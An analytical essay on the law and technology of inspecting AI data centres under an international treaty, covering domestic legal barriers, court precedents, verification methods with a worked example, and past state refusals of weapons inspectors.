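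Another section of the U.S. Code allows the president to deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The convention contains no such veto, and its Article XXII forbids reservations to its main text. A president who used this power to block a challenge inspection would break the treaty, even though American law allows the refusal. The president can also object to individual inspectors, giving great weight to any risk they pose to the country's security or "economic well-being", and courts cannot review the objection.

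### China's approval rules

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Regulators can fine a company up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for breaking this rule. If the consequences are serious, they can fine it up to 5 million yuan and revoke its business licence.

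Article 36 might not apply to an international inspectorate, which is arguably neither a court nor a police force, but a company would be unwise to rely on that reading without asking the Chinese authorities. The same article requires those authorities to handle foreign requests according to China's treaties, so an AI treaty could specify in advance when they must approve a request.

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, is a bigger obstacle. It covers secrets in science, technology and the economy as well as defence, and requires official approval before anyone shares them with foreigners. Officials have considerable discretion over what to classify, and could probably declare a model's test results secret after inspectors had asked for them.

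China has a mechanism for carrying out some Council orders. Article 35 of its 2023 Foreign Relations Law requires organisations and individuals in China to comply with binding Chapter VII sanctions resolutions and "related measures" once the foreign ministry has announced them. An order to admit inspectors might count as a related measure, though the drafters presumably had trade bans and frozen assets in mind. The Chinese government would rarely be in the position of an American president who wants to comply with an access mandate but lacks the legal power, so a Chinese refusal would almost always be a political choice.

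### European courts and Security Council orders

European judges have struck down laws that carried out UN Security Council decisions. In 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had never seen the evidence or had a chance to answer it. The judges said they were reviewing the EU regulation and not the UN resolution, which remained binding under international law. They gave the EU three months to correct the procedure. If the EU had unfrozen the money instead, its member states would have had to choose between obeying the Security Council and obeying their own court.

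The European Court of Human Rights reduced this conflict in *Al-Dulimi* (2016). Switzerland had frozen the assets of an Iraqi whom the UN had listed as a former official of Saddam Hussein's government, and planned to confiscate them. Swiss courts checked only that his name was on the list. The European Court held that the Security Council resolution did not clearly forbid further review, so the Swiss courts should have made sure the listing wasn't arbitrary. It could therefore find a violation without deciding whether the Council's orders prevail over human rights treaties under Article 103 of the UN Charter.

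A British case is closer to the American problem. The United Nations Act 1946 lets the government carry out Article 41 measures without a new statute. In *Ahmed* (2010) the UK Supreme Court quashed asset freezes that the government had imposed under the Act, because its general wording did not authorise such severe restrictions on basic rights. Parliament passed an emergency law within weeks. If a government used the Act to send foreign inspectors into a London AI laboratory, it could expect a similar challenge.

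None of these cases concerned inspections, but a company could use them to demand a hearing. In a 2002 case about French competition investigators, the human rights court also held that the right to respect for one's home can protect a company's offices. A European law on AI inspections would therefore need some form of judicial control. That needn't cause much delay if a judge can approve the visit beforehand and hear the company's complaints afterwards.

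The EU treaties add a reservation for national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France could rely on these articles if the European Commission asked about a model that the French army used. It could not rely on them to refuse a UN request, because they only divide powers between the EU and its members. If the EU passed a regulation to carry out an access mandate, member states would probably still need their own laws for military sites.

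The gap between international and national law is smaller in the Netherlands. Under Articles 93 and 94 of its constitution, a published treaty provision or decision of an international body can prevail over a Dutch statute if the content of that provision or decision can bind everyone directly. A precise duty on data centre operators might meet this condition, but an instruction to governments to "ensure cooperation" would not.

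### What international courts do about secret evidence

The most useful ruling on secrecy came from the ICTY, the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. Its prosecutors wanted Croatian military documents for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, and Croatia objected on national security grounds. In *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (1997), the appeals judges held that the tribunal could issue binding orders requiring states to produce documents. They quashed the subpoenas against Croatia and its defence minister because a subpoena threatens a penalty that the tribunal could not impose on a state. But prosecutors could still seek "a binding order to Croatia alone", according to the ICTY's *Subpoena issue* (1997).

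The judges accepted that international law normally protects a state's security matters from outside interference. But IRMCT's *Act of state doctrine* records that they relied on the Chapter VII exception in Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, as the tribunal had in the Tadić case. Croatia therefore could not withhold documents simply by calling them sensitive. An AI inspectorate that the Security Council created under Chapter VII could rely on the same exception, but one based only on a treaty would need that treaty to include a secrecy clause.

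The tribunal gave states some protection. Prosecutors had to identify specific documents and explain their relevance. A single judge could read sensitive documents in private, return the irrelevant ones and let the state black out parts of the rest. Under this standard, a demand for one AI agent's logs from the week of an accident would be much easier to defend than a demand for "all safety records", which would probably be too broad.

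*International Criminal Tribunals and State Sources of Proof* (2004) notes that the Yugoslav tribunal's power to review states' secrecy claims may conflict with the more protective rules of the newer International Criminal Court. Under Article 72 of that court's founding treaty, the judges can often only report a refusal and draw inferences from it. The Yugoslav tribunal could not enforce its orders either. IWPR's *The Appeals Chamber 'Subpoena Decision'* (1997) pointed out that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, other states and international organisations.

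The International Court of Justice has been more lenient with states that withhold evidence. Its statute allows it to ask for documents and take "formal note" of a refusal. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain cited naval secrecy and would not produce some of its orders to its warships, and the judges declined to hold this against it. They also let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence of what Albania knew about the mines, because Albania's exclusive control of its waters made direct proof hard to get. A country trying to prove what happened inside a foreign data centre could ask for the same treatment.

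The Court was cautious again in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, and Bosnia asked the Court to order it to produce complete copies. The Court declined, partly because Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. It later found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it. Vice-President Awn Al-Khasawneh argued in dissent that the missing passages might well have clarified Serbia's role. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting a tribunal presume that withheld logs would have supported the other side.

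The Court has since shown that it can order access for investigators. In May 2024, in South Africa's case against Israel under the Genocide Convention, it voted 13 to 2 to order Israel to ensure "unimpeded access" to Gaza for UN-mandated bodies investigating allegations of genocide. The convention has no inspection system, but the judges made the order to protect the parties' rights while the case continued, including by preserving evidence.

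A country that wanted logs after an AI accident would need a case the Court could hear before it could get an order of this kind. Israel and South Africa had both accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention. No AI treaty in force has a clause giving the Court comparable jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force.

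### Trade secrets and source code

A government might also refuse access because it has promised other countries that it would protect companies' secrets. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect confidential business information. But it targets dishonest commercial practices, such as a competitor stealing a formula, and does not forbid official inspections. Article 73 also lets members carry out their UN Charter obligations on peace and security.

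The source-code clauses in newer trade agreements are more specific. Supporters wanted them to stop governments from demanding a company's code as a condition of selling in their market. Article 19.16 of the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) bars a party from making such demands of another party's companies, and it covers algorithms expressed in the code. It doesn't stop the US government from demanding an American company's code, but it could apply if Canada demanded code from an American company with servers in Quebec.

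USMCA makes an exception for a party's regulators and courts, which can require source code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. An international inspector is not a Canadian regulator, so Canada would do better to have its own officials demand the code and bring the inspector along. The exception fits an accident inquiry well but continuous monitoring less well, because a company could argue that permanent access is not a specific investigation.

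The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom, has a similar clause without that exception for regulators. However, the clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A developer would struggle to describe an unreleased model as mass-market. Both agreements also have security exceptions broad enough to cover a Security Council order.

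Clauses that ban demands for source code probably protect AI companies less than the companies would like. It is doubtful that they cover model weights, which come from training rather than from programmers. Incident logs and chip counts are even further from the usual meaning of source code. The US government has also become less keen on such clauses, and in October 2023 it withdrew its support for one in World Trade Organization talks to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

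### An inspector at a data centre in Texas

Suppose the United States has ratified an AI inspection treaty but Congress has passed no law to carry it out. An inspector arrives at a data centre near Dallas with a valid mandate to examine the logs of a training run. One company owns the building, another owns the chips, and an AI developer rents them.

In the United States, a site's operator can turn away an international inspector and treat her as a trespasser if she refuses to leave. Legal immunity might protect her from arrest, but it would not give her a right to enter. If she asked a court to order the operator to admit her, the court would probably dismiss the request, as in *Diggs v. Richardson*, and after *Medellín v. Texas* the president could not simply direct the operator to cooperate. The operator might even break the law by letting her in, since export controls can restrict what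 a foreign national may see. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also limits when companies may hand over their customers' stored messages.

The Senate could try to avoid this by approving a treaty that expressly takes effect as domestic law. That would help, but the Fourth Amendment would still apply, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Congress would also have to pass a statute to create criminal penalties and fund the system. The chemical weapons act is a reasonable starting point, though it would need many changes.

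| Subject | Chemical weapons act | What an AI act would need |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to admit | No one may wilfully refuse or obstruct an authorised inspection | The same duty for the building's owner, the chips' owner and the developer |
| Routine warrant | Available for sites that must report data | A duty to report large chip clusters and training runs |
| Warrant on suspicion | Requires probable cause of a violation | Clear offences, such as hiding a cluster or destroying incident logs |
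| Records | Excludes research and personnel data unless the convention requires them | Express access to training logs, test results and relevant staff messages |
| Copies | Chemical samples may not leave the country for analysis | Rules on which logs may leave, and secure rooms for testing weights |
| Other laws | Written for chemical plants | Permission under export and privacy laws to show inspectors what the treaty covers |
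| Losses | Companies can seek compensation from the US government | The same right, with enough money behind it |
| Presidential refusal | Allowed if an inspection may threaten national security | No such power, or one that matches an exception in the treaty |

The research exclusion would be particularly damaging if Congress copied it unchanged, because almost everything an inspector would want to know about an unreleased model is research data. The chemical weapons act limits the damage by making an exception for data the convention requires, so an AI treaty would have to list the records it covers instead of referring only to "relevant information".

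Compensation matters because the US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. If an inspector leaked a developer's weights, the developer could claim that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation. The claim could run to billions of dollars, which might make Congress reluctant to let inspectors see the weights.

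The penalties would also have to be much higher. The chemical weapons act originally allowed a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day of obstruction. At that rate, keeping inspectors out for a year would cost

365 × $25,000 ≈ $9.1 million,

or about 0.3% of the price of 100,000 advanced chips at $30,000 each. A company with something to hide might regard that as a bargain. A daily fine tied to worldwide turnover, or a power to switch off the chips until inspectors had seen the logs, would be harder to ignore.

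With a suitable act in force, US officials would accompany the inspector and ask the operator for consent. If the operator refused, they would ask a judge for a warrant, without having to tell the operator. They would have to show that the site was on the register and that the agency had chosen it properly. Once the judge issued the warrant, the operator would have to let the inspector in. But if Congress had included a presidential veto like the one in the chemical weapons act, the president could still call off the visit. Unless the treaty allowed for that, the United States would be in breach even though the operator had done nothing wrong.

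## Whether inspectors can check AI systems without taking secrets

A government that wants to keep inspectors out will probably argue that they would learn too much. It might say that nobody can judge a frontier AI system properly without its weights, that the same data centre may handle military work, and that the logs contain whatever users typed into the model. A similar concern, about the biotechnology industry's trade secrets, is one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

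Inspectors often need an answer rather than the material that contains it. A yes-or-no test result, for example, reveals far less than a copy of the model. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a host hide things, provided it still tries to answer the inspectors' question.

### Managed access at a chemical plant

In a challenge inspection, the inspection team and the host negotiate how much of each building the team will see. Under the convention's Verification Annex, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may ask the team to pick buildings at random instead of visiting them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It may also limit chemical analysis to testing for chemicals on the convention's lists and their breakdown products, so the team can learn that a sample contains no sarin without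 learning the recipe for a company's new drug.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The team's final report describes how much access and cooperation it received, so there will be a record if the host covers everything.

No party appears to have requested a challenge inspection, so states have tried these rules mainly in practice exercises. Nuclear inspectors have used the same idea in actual inspections. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors check the surrounding pipes and valves, which helped them account for the uranium without seeing the centrifuges.

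### The equivalent for AI

Managed access carries over most easily to compute. Inspectors can count servers and read serial numbers while the host covers screens and unrelated equipment. Harack and colleagues think it exceedingly unlikely that someone walking through a data centre, using only her senses, would learn anything highly sensitive. That seems right for commercial sites, but an army may regard even the location of its chips as secret.

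For models, the equivalent of a restricted chemical analysis is a restricted test. The inspectors bring the questions, the company runs them on its own computers, and the inspectors receive a pass or a fail. If the test requires retraining the model, the company's engineers can do that on site, so the weights never leave.

For incident records, inspectors could follow the procedure the Yugoslav tribunal used for Croatian military documents. They would make a narrow request, and a trusted outsider would read any disputed passages in private. The company could also replace users' names with codes. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from the published report. Under managed access, OpenAI could still have asked for cuts, but it would also have had to find another way to answer the investigators' question.

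An AI treaty should not copy the rule that lets the host of a chemical plant inspection switch off its computers. Inspectors can usually check a chemical plant without using its computers, but at a data centre the computers are what they need to examine.

### What each method reveals

Once inspectors have checked the chips against the state's declaration, they can seal the racks and put cameras at the doors so that nobody can move a chip without leaving a trace, but this doesn't show what the chips compute.

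Energy meters also give inspectors a rough measure of how much computing a chip is doing, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. Inspectors can't use a meter to tell a training run from a weather simulation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 methods, found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Harack and colleagues warn that a thousand readings a second from a single chip can leak data from the model running on it, but they see no such danger in aggregated totals.

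Inspectors can monitor network traffic using hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the company kept the data. The inspectors could later pick some hashes at random, and the company would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The company could watch everything the device sent to the inspectors. The method would give good evidence about traffic, but only indirect evidence about work whose results stay inside the building.

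A chip location check measures how quickly a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer comes back within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Several servers together can show which country a chip is in without giving its exact address. The result is only as reliable as the chip's protection of the secret key that identifies it, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

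Inspectors can check a training run itself by repeating parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes a way to do this for scientific models. The developer divides the run into short segments, saves the weights at the start and end of each, and records hashes of this material before anyone knows which segments the verifier will choose. The verifier then picks some segments at random, repeats each one from its saved starting weights with the same data, and measures how close the result is to the saved ending weights. This is much stronger evidence than an energy reading, but the computer doing the checking needs the weights and the training data.

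Harack and colleagues would therefore do such checks in a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. Neither side could take anything out without the other's agreement, and the inspectors would learn only whether the segments matched. Security would be a serious problem, because both governments would be sending some of their most valuable files to one building. Harack and colleagues accept that parts of this problem have no publicly known robust solution. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order".

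Inspectors can evaluate a model inside the developer's facility, so the weights don't have to leave it. Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them in advance could train the model to answer them. Some recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to let the model and the test run together without either side seeing the other's data. A hash of the weights can confirm that the tested model is the same one the company sells. Passing the test is still weak evidence that the model is safe, because the testers may have missed a better way of bringing out a dangerous ability.

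Human experts could handle cases that automated tests can't settle. In the strictest version Harack and colleagues describe, the experts could see parts of the secret material but report only a yes or a no. Some might afterwards have to stay away from AI companies for years, or even live in isolation. Harack and colleagues think this extreme would usually be unworkable, and it would also make recruitment difficult.

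Hashes are also the simplest way to prove that logs haven't been altered. If a company files a hash of each day's logs with an agency, the agency can tell if the company changes them after an accident, but learns nothing about their contents until it asks to see them. The hash can't show that the logs were complete or accurate when it was filed. The prototype in *AIBoMGen* (2026) applies the same idea to training records, though so far only for models that handle tables and images. A more ambitious technique, the zero-knowledge proof, could let a company prove a statement about its files without revealing them, but Harack and colleagues consider it impractical at scale for now.

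### How ready the methods are

| Method | Existing hardware? | Estimated time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing | Yes | Could start immediately (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Energy monitoring | Yes, for rough totals | Ready now; identifying AI work reliably needs more engineering (Ansari) |
| Network hashes | Needs a new device that fits existing data centres | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration (Cankaya and colleagues) |
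| Chip location checks | Yes, with new software on recent chips | Less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers (Ansari) |
| Re-running training | The chips exist, but not a trusted place to do it | Still needs research (Ansari); possible within a few years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| Evaluation at the developer's site | Yes | Already in use; existing chips may not protect secrets against a powerful state (Scher and Thiergart) |
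| Proofs about logs | Yes for hashes | Zero-knowledge proofs still need too much computing (Harack and colleagues) |

The slowest option is to build meters into new chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a secure processor that inspectors could add to existing chips. In November 2024, they thought one version could be ready in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had yet made the leading design or tested it against physical attack. Scher and Thiergart's estimate may still have been reasonable, since they assumed that governments wanted the device.

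Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. None of the three surveys gives a price for a complete verification system.

In the meantime, people can do some of the checking through whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as relatively simple and well precedented, although they depend on how loyal staff are to their employer. Scher and Thiergart add that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. This partly supports the objection about secrets, because it means inspections would be most intrusive in the system's first years.

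### One inspection from declaration to finding

Suppose that a state declares a data centre for a 90-day period, and that the network device and a small trusted cluster already exist. All the numbers are illustrative. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.

| Stage | Declared | Checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000, in 6,250 servers of eight | One chip in each of 300 random servers | All 300 serial numbers match |
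| Energy | 62 million chip-hours of training, 34 million of serving users, 12 million idle | One sealed meter for the whole site | 101 million kilowatt-hours |
| Training run | 20,000 saved segments | 60 random segments re-run | 59 match at once, one after a correction |
| Serving users | Hashes of all traffic | 3,200 random records | All match |

The sample of chips is small but informative. If 1% of the servers were missing or held the wrong chips, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

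1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

For the energy check, assume that a busy chip and its cooling use 1 kilowatt and an idle one 0.3. The declaration then implies

96 million × 1 + 12 million × 0.3 = 99.6 million kilowatt-hours.

The meter shows 1.4 million kilowatt-hours more than expected. A warm month could explain that, since cooling would have used more power. But an idle chip that starts working uses an extra 0.7 kilowatts, so the gap could also represent 2 million chip-hours of undeclared work. If each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of it, that work comes to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk, but almost three times the limit of 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft treaty.

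The inspectors next re-run 60 training segments. Each takes 3,100 chip-hours, so a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips needs about eight days. If 5% of the segments were false, the chance of catching at least one would be about 95%. If only 1% were false, the inspectors would need to re-run about 300 segments over 39 days to have the same chance. One segment does not match at first. The operator's log shows that a chip broke down and training restarted from an earlier point. When the inspectors repeat the segment with the corrected record, it matches.

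To check the computing used to serve users, the inspectors rely on the network hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of detecting false records if one in a thousand is false. Records differ in size, so this doesn't mean the inspectors have verified 99.9% of the computing.

The chips and sampled records match the declaration, but up to 2 million chip-hours need an explanation, so the inspectors ask for the cooling records. They leave with 300 serial numbers, an energy total, the log of one breakdown and a set of yes-or-no results. They don't have the model weights or any user's conversations. However, the trusted cluster held both for a time, so keeping the state's secrets safe depended on that cluster's security.

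Sampling also keeps the number of inspectors manageable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If an inspector could check 300 chips a day for 220 days a year, checking every chip once would take about 306 inspectors a year. Sampling 300 chips at each of 1,000 sites would take five inspectors. For comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), an Uppsala University analysis of past arms control inspections.

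None of this shows whether the state has another data centre that it hasn't declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding undeclared data centres to become impossible sooner than monitoring known ones, as developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

### Why AI is harder than uranium or chemicals

Chemical and nuclear inspectors already deal with materials that have both civilian and military uses. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, and enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore draw the contrast a little too sharply when they point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. But nuclear inspectors can measure enrichment, and most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about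 90%. There is no comparable measurement of how dangerous an AI model is.

A treaty can partly avoid this problem by imposing duties that inspectors can check, such as declaring large training runs, carrying out certain tests and keeping logs. That would make inspections fairer and quicker, but a model could pass every required test and still be dangerous.

Copying is a harder problem, because nothing goes missing when someone steals a copy of a model. Inspectors can confirm which model a company is running today, but can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Supporters of inspection can reply that serving millions of users still takes a lot of chips, so inspectors can monitor compute instead, but this argument is much weaker when someone needs to run only a few copies. Digital records do give inspectors one advantage over chemists, who can't rerun last year's reaction with the original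 ingredients, because inspectors can repeat a saved part of a training run months later.

Judging a model also takes scarce expertise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. National institutes could lend staff to an inspectorate, and automated tests would let it work with fewer experts. It would still need some who can tell when a test has become useless, the same people companies most want to hire.

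The rules would also go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change substantially every six to 24 months. States can put technical details in an annex that is easier to amend than the treaty. The chemical weapons treaty has such a procedure, and its members used it in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of banned chemicals. That change came more than a year and a half after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, so an AI inspectorate would need a faster procedure.

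The objection about secrets remains strong for military systems. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work. They advise states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspecting a data centre doesn't expose that equipment. This would protect a missile laboratory, for example, but it doesn't help much when the secret is the AI model itself.

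### What a mandate should specify

An access mandate should list the questions inspectors may ask, the least intrusive method that can answer each one, and the conditions under which they may go further. For example, inspectors might begin with chip counts and energy totals, and re-run training only if more than a million chip-hours remained unexplained. The 2 million unexplained chip-hours in the example above would meet that condition. Because both sides would have agreed to the limit in advance, the host couldn't call the request excessive, and the inspectors couldn't demand the model's weights on the first day.

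The mandate should let the host protect unrelated secrets, but require it to offer another way of answering the inspectors' question within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours for logs and a week for a model test. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires "every reasonable effort" to provide an alternative, which leaves a lot of room for argument. The IAEA's Additional Protocol has a better standard. It allows managed access only if inspectors can still do what is needed to give credible assurance that the state has no undeclared nuclear material. An AI version could apply the same test to undeclared training runs.

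The two sides will still disagree about some requests. A small panel of technical experts, approved by the parties in advance, could decide within days which method to use while the operator preserves the evidence. No government is likely to rely on promises alone after the discovery that American spies had worked in the UN inspection teams in Iraq, so the mandate should say exactly what inspectors may take away, let the host examine their equipment, and set penalties for leaks.

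Finally, the mandate needs a temporary procedure for each method that isn't ready. For example, until a trusted cluster exists, the company's engineers could re-run the chosen segments on site while inspectors watch. Without such procedures, a government could ratify the treaty and then refuse every request to check a training run because nobody had built a secure way to do it.

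## What has happened when states refused inspectors

Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran all had a binding duty to admit inspectors, and each kept them out at some point. Iraq's duty came mainly from the Security Council and North Korea's from a treaty, while Syria and Iran had duties from both sources. None of the four had a veto in the Council, so they should have been easier to compel than the United States or China would be over AI.

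### Iraq, 1991–2003

The Council's 1991 order let inspectors visit any site they chose, and a UN trade embargo was to stay in place until Iraq disarmed. Iraq began obstructing the inspectors within weeks. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team that was trying to photograph lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi officials trapped 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. The Council insisted, and the team left with the papers.

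The inspectors still supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but inspectors traced its imports of a substance for growing bacteria and found that it had bought far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents. It did not admit putting them into weapons until August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

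Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors altogether in October 1998. They left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days to punish it for obstructing inspections. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years.

Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, as an American invasion force gathered nearby. By March 2003 they had found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. American search teams later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about what the United States would do if he kept the inspectors out.

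### North Korea, 1992–1994

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. The country declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium on several occasions, so it probably had more than it had declared. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that might hold waste from the separation. North Korea said they were military sites and refused to open them.

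In February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection in North Korea. On 12 March North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May, with China abstaining, the Council passed resolution 825, which only "calls upon" North Korea to reconsider.

After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it would have taken effect. But in spring 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to work out how much plutonium it had made. An AI company could easily destroy evidence in a similar way, by overwriting its logs while diplomats negotiated access to them.

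The US government considered sanctions and air strikes, but settled on a deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal postponed the special inspection until a large part of the reactor project was complete, a stage it never reached. Inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. The next month, North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

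The safeguards agreement had let inspectors catch a false declaration within months, but it did not get them into the two buildings. Inspectors were able to monitor the others for eight years because the state was promised oil and reactors.

### Syria after 2013

Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in September 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb it. Russia, Syria's main ally, wanted to prevent the bombing. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships took the last of them away in June 2014, during the civil war.

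Inspectors from the OPCW, the international watchdog, soon doubted that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was complete. Syria amended it many times, and talks about the remaining gaps stalled in 2021 after Syria refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts.

The Security Council had also set up a joint UN–OPCW investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In late 2017, as the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people, Russia vetoed attempts to extend their mandate. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions in February 2017, so the Council never imposed the Chapter VII measures it had threatened in 2013.

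No member of the OPCW has a veto, and in 2018 the members voted to create their own investigation team. Syria refused to admit the team, which worked from samples, witnesses and other evidence from outside government control. In 2020 it attributed three chemical attacks to the Syrian air force, and the next year the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. The United States bombed Syria over chemical attacks in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018, each time without the UN Security Council's authorisation. Inspectors got much wider cooperation only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successor invited them back.

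### Iran since June 2025

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with it, after years of poor answers about nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Access was first lost when the IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. Iran then refused access on 2 July, when its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The IAEA replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

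The most worrying gap concerns uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to the roughly 90% that weapons use. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the rest was an estimate. The stockpile would contain up to

440.9 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kg

of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb. The IAEA treats 25 kg as roughly enough for one weapon. This fits its estimate, which La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports, that Iran could make up to ten weapons if it enriched the material further.

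Inspectors no longer know where the uranium is. In February 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles in commercial satellite images regularly using the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA has also never visited an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan just before the war, and doesn't know exactly where it is.

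In September 2025 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By November inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the bombing had missed, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). But Iran had already called the Cairo agreement void, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and formally ended it on 20 November, the day the Board asked for regular reports on the uranium stockpile. Inspections stopped after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and since then Iran has let inspectors into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

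#### Sanctions that a veto could not stop

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through a procedure known as "snapback", set out in the resolution that endorsed Iran's 2015 nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so the veto, which can normally block sanctions, could help restore them.

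Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025. A draft that would have extended the relief from sanctions won only four votes on 26 September, with nine against, according to UN records, so they didn't need a veto. An earlier draft had also failed. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China say that the procedure was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025.

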